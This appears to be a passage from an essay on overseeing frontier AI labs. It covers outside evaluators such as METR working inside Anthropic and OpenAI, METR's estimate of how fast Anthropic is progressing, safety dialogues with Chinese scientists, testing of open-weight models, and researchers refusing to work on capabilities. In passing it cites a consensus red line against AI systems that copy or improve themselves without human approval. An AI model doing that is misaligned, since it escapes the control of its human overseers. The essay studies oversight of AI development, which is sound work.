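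Evaluators inside AI companies can see the work for themselves. Anthropic promised several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. By October 2026 it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which it published. OpenAI has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

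METR has shown that it will disagree with a company that gives it information. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's case that automated research posed little risk, and found the conclusion inadequately supported (METR, 2026). It criticised the sample size and questions in a staff survey, and said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. But METR also noted that the company's case rested heavily on internal tests and monitoring that the public couldn't see. METR itself could see only part of this evidence.

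METR could measure more with access to Anthropic than from outside. Between August and October, it used internal data, scores for unreleased models and staff interviews to estimate how fast the company was progressing. According to a summary by Globaia, METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast wouldn't have surprised METR. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, mostly because it helped human researchers. An OpenAI employee could learn a good deal from repeated measurements like these about whether Anthropic was slowing down.

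Evaluators can detect a change of pace, weak safeguards or policy violations. They might miss a project that managers deliberately hid from them, and they can't order anyone to stop. They also need employees who will talk to them, which is why the dismissal of METR's technical contact at OpenAI matters. Companies admit evaluators voluntarily, so the company with the most to hide can refuse them access.

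**Contacts with Chinese scientists.** An American researcher cannot learn from any of this what is happening in China. Chinese and Western scientists have met since 2023 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. After a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants published a *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. It opposed AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, or that help people make weapons of mass destruction. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

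At such meetings, scientists can learn whether their counterparts on the other side share their fears, and they could work out inspection methods before governments want them, as Pugwash did for chemical weapons. But the meetings can't uncover a secret training run. Many participants are professors who may not know what companies are doing, and a Chinese engineer who did know might be in danger if he revealed it. Matthew Meselson's years of friendly discussion with Soviet doctors left him with the wrong explanation for the anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk.

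Outsiders can test open-weight models without anyone's cooperation. AISI was able to test the hacking ability of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because their developers had released the parameters. If Chinese companies claimed to have stopped making models more dangerous, foreign laboratories could check the claim by testing each new release. But these tests would not cover unreleased models, which matter most if AI is doing the research.

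### Brake, signal or gesture?

Alex Turner campaigned against Google's Pentagon contract on the idea that refusal by a few hard-to-replace people could stop it. This is plausible, because executives can drop a contract while the rest of the business continues. To slow capability research, people would have to refuse at several companies at once. Judging by how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models, this would probably delay progress by months, unless Chinese researchers also refused. A delay of months could be valuable if governments or safety researchers were ready to use it.

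Others, such as John Schulman and Leo Gao, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, hope mainly to persuade governments to act. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted a slowdown and binding safety rules. As with the Star Wars boycott, persuasion could work even if every objector is replaceable. But politicians can more easily doubt the sincerity of people who sign a warning and go back to training models. Kokotajlo was harder to dismiss because he was willing to lose $2 million.

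Refusal could also achieve nothing except to hand the lead to less responsible competitors, a fear Samuel Marks mentioned. This is a serious objection to one company stopping, or to a safety team resigning, when competitors are only months behind. It doesn't apply to a refusal that spreads across all the leading companies. A short lead also limits what the careful company gains by staying ahead. If its rivals are three months behind, it has about three months to make a dangerous model safe before somebody else has one too.
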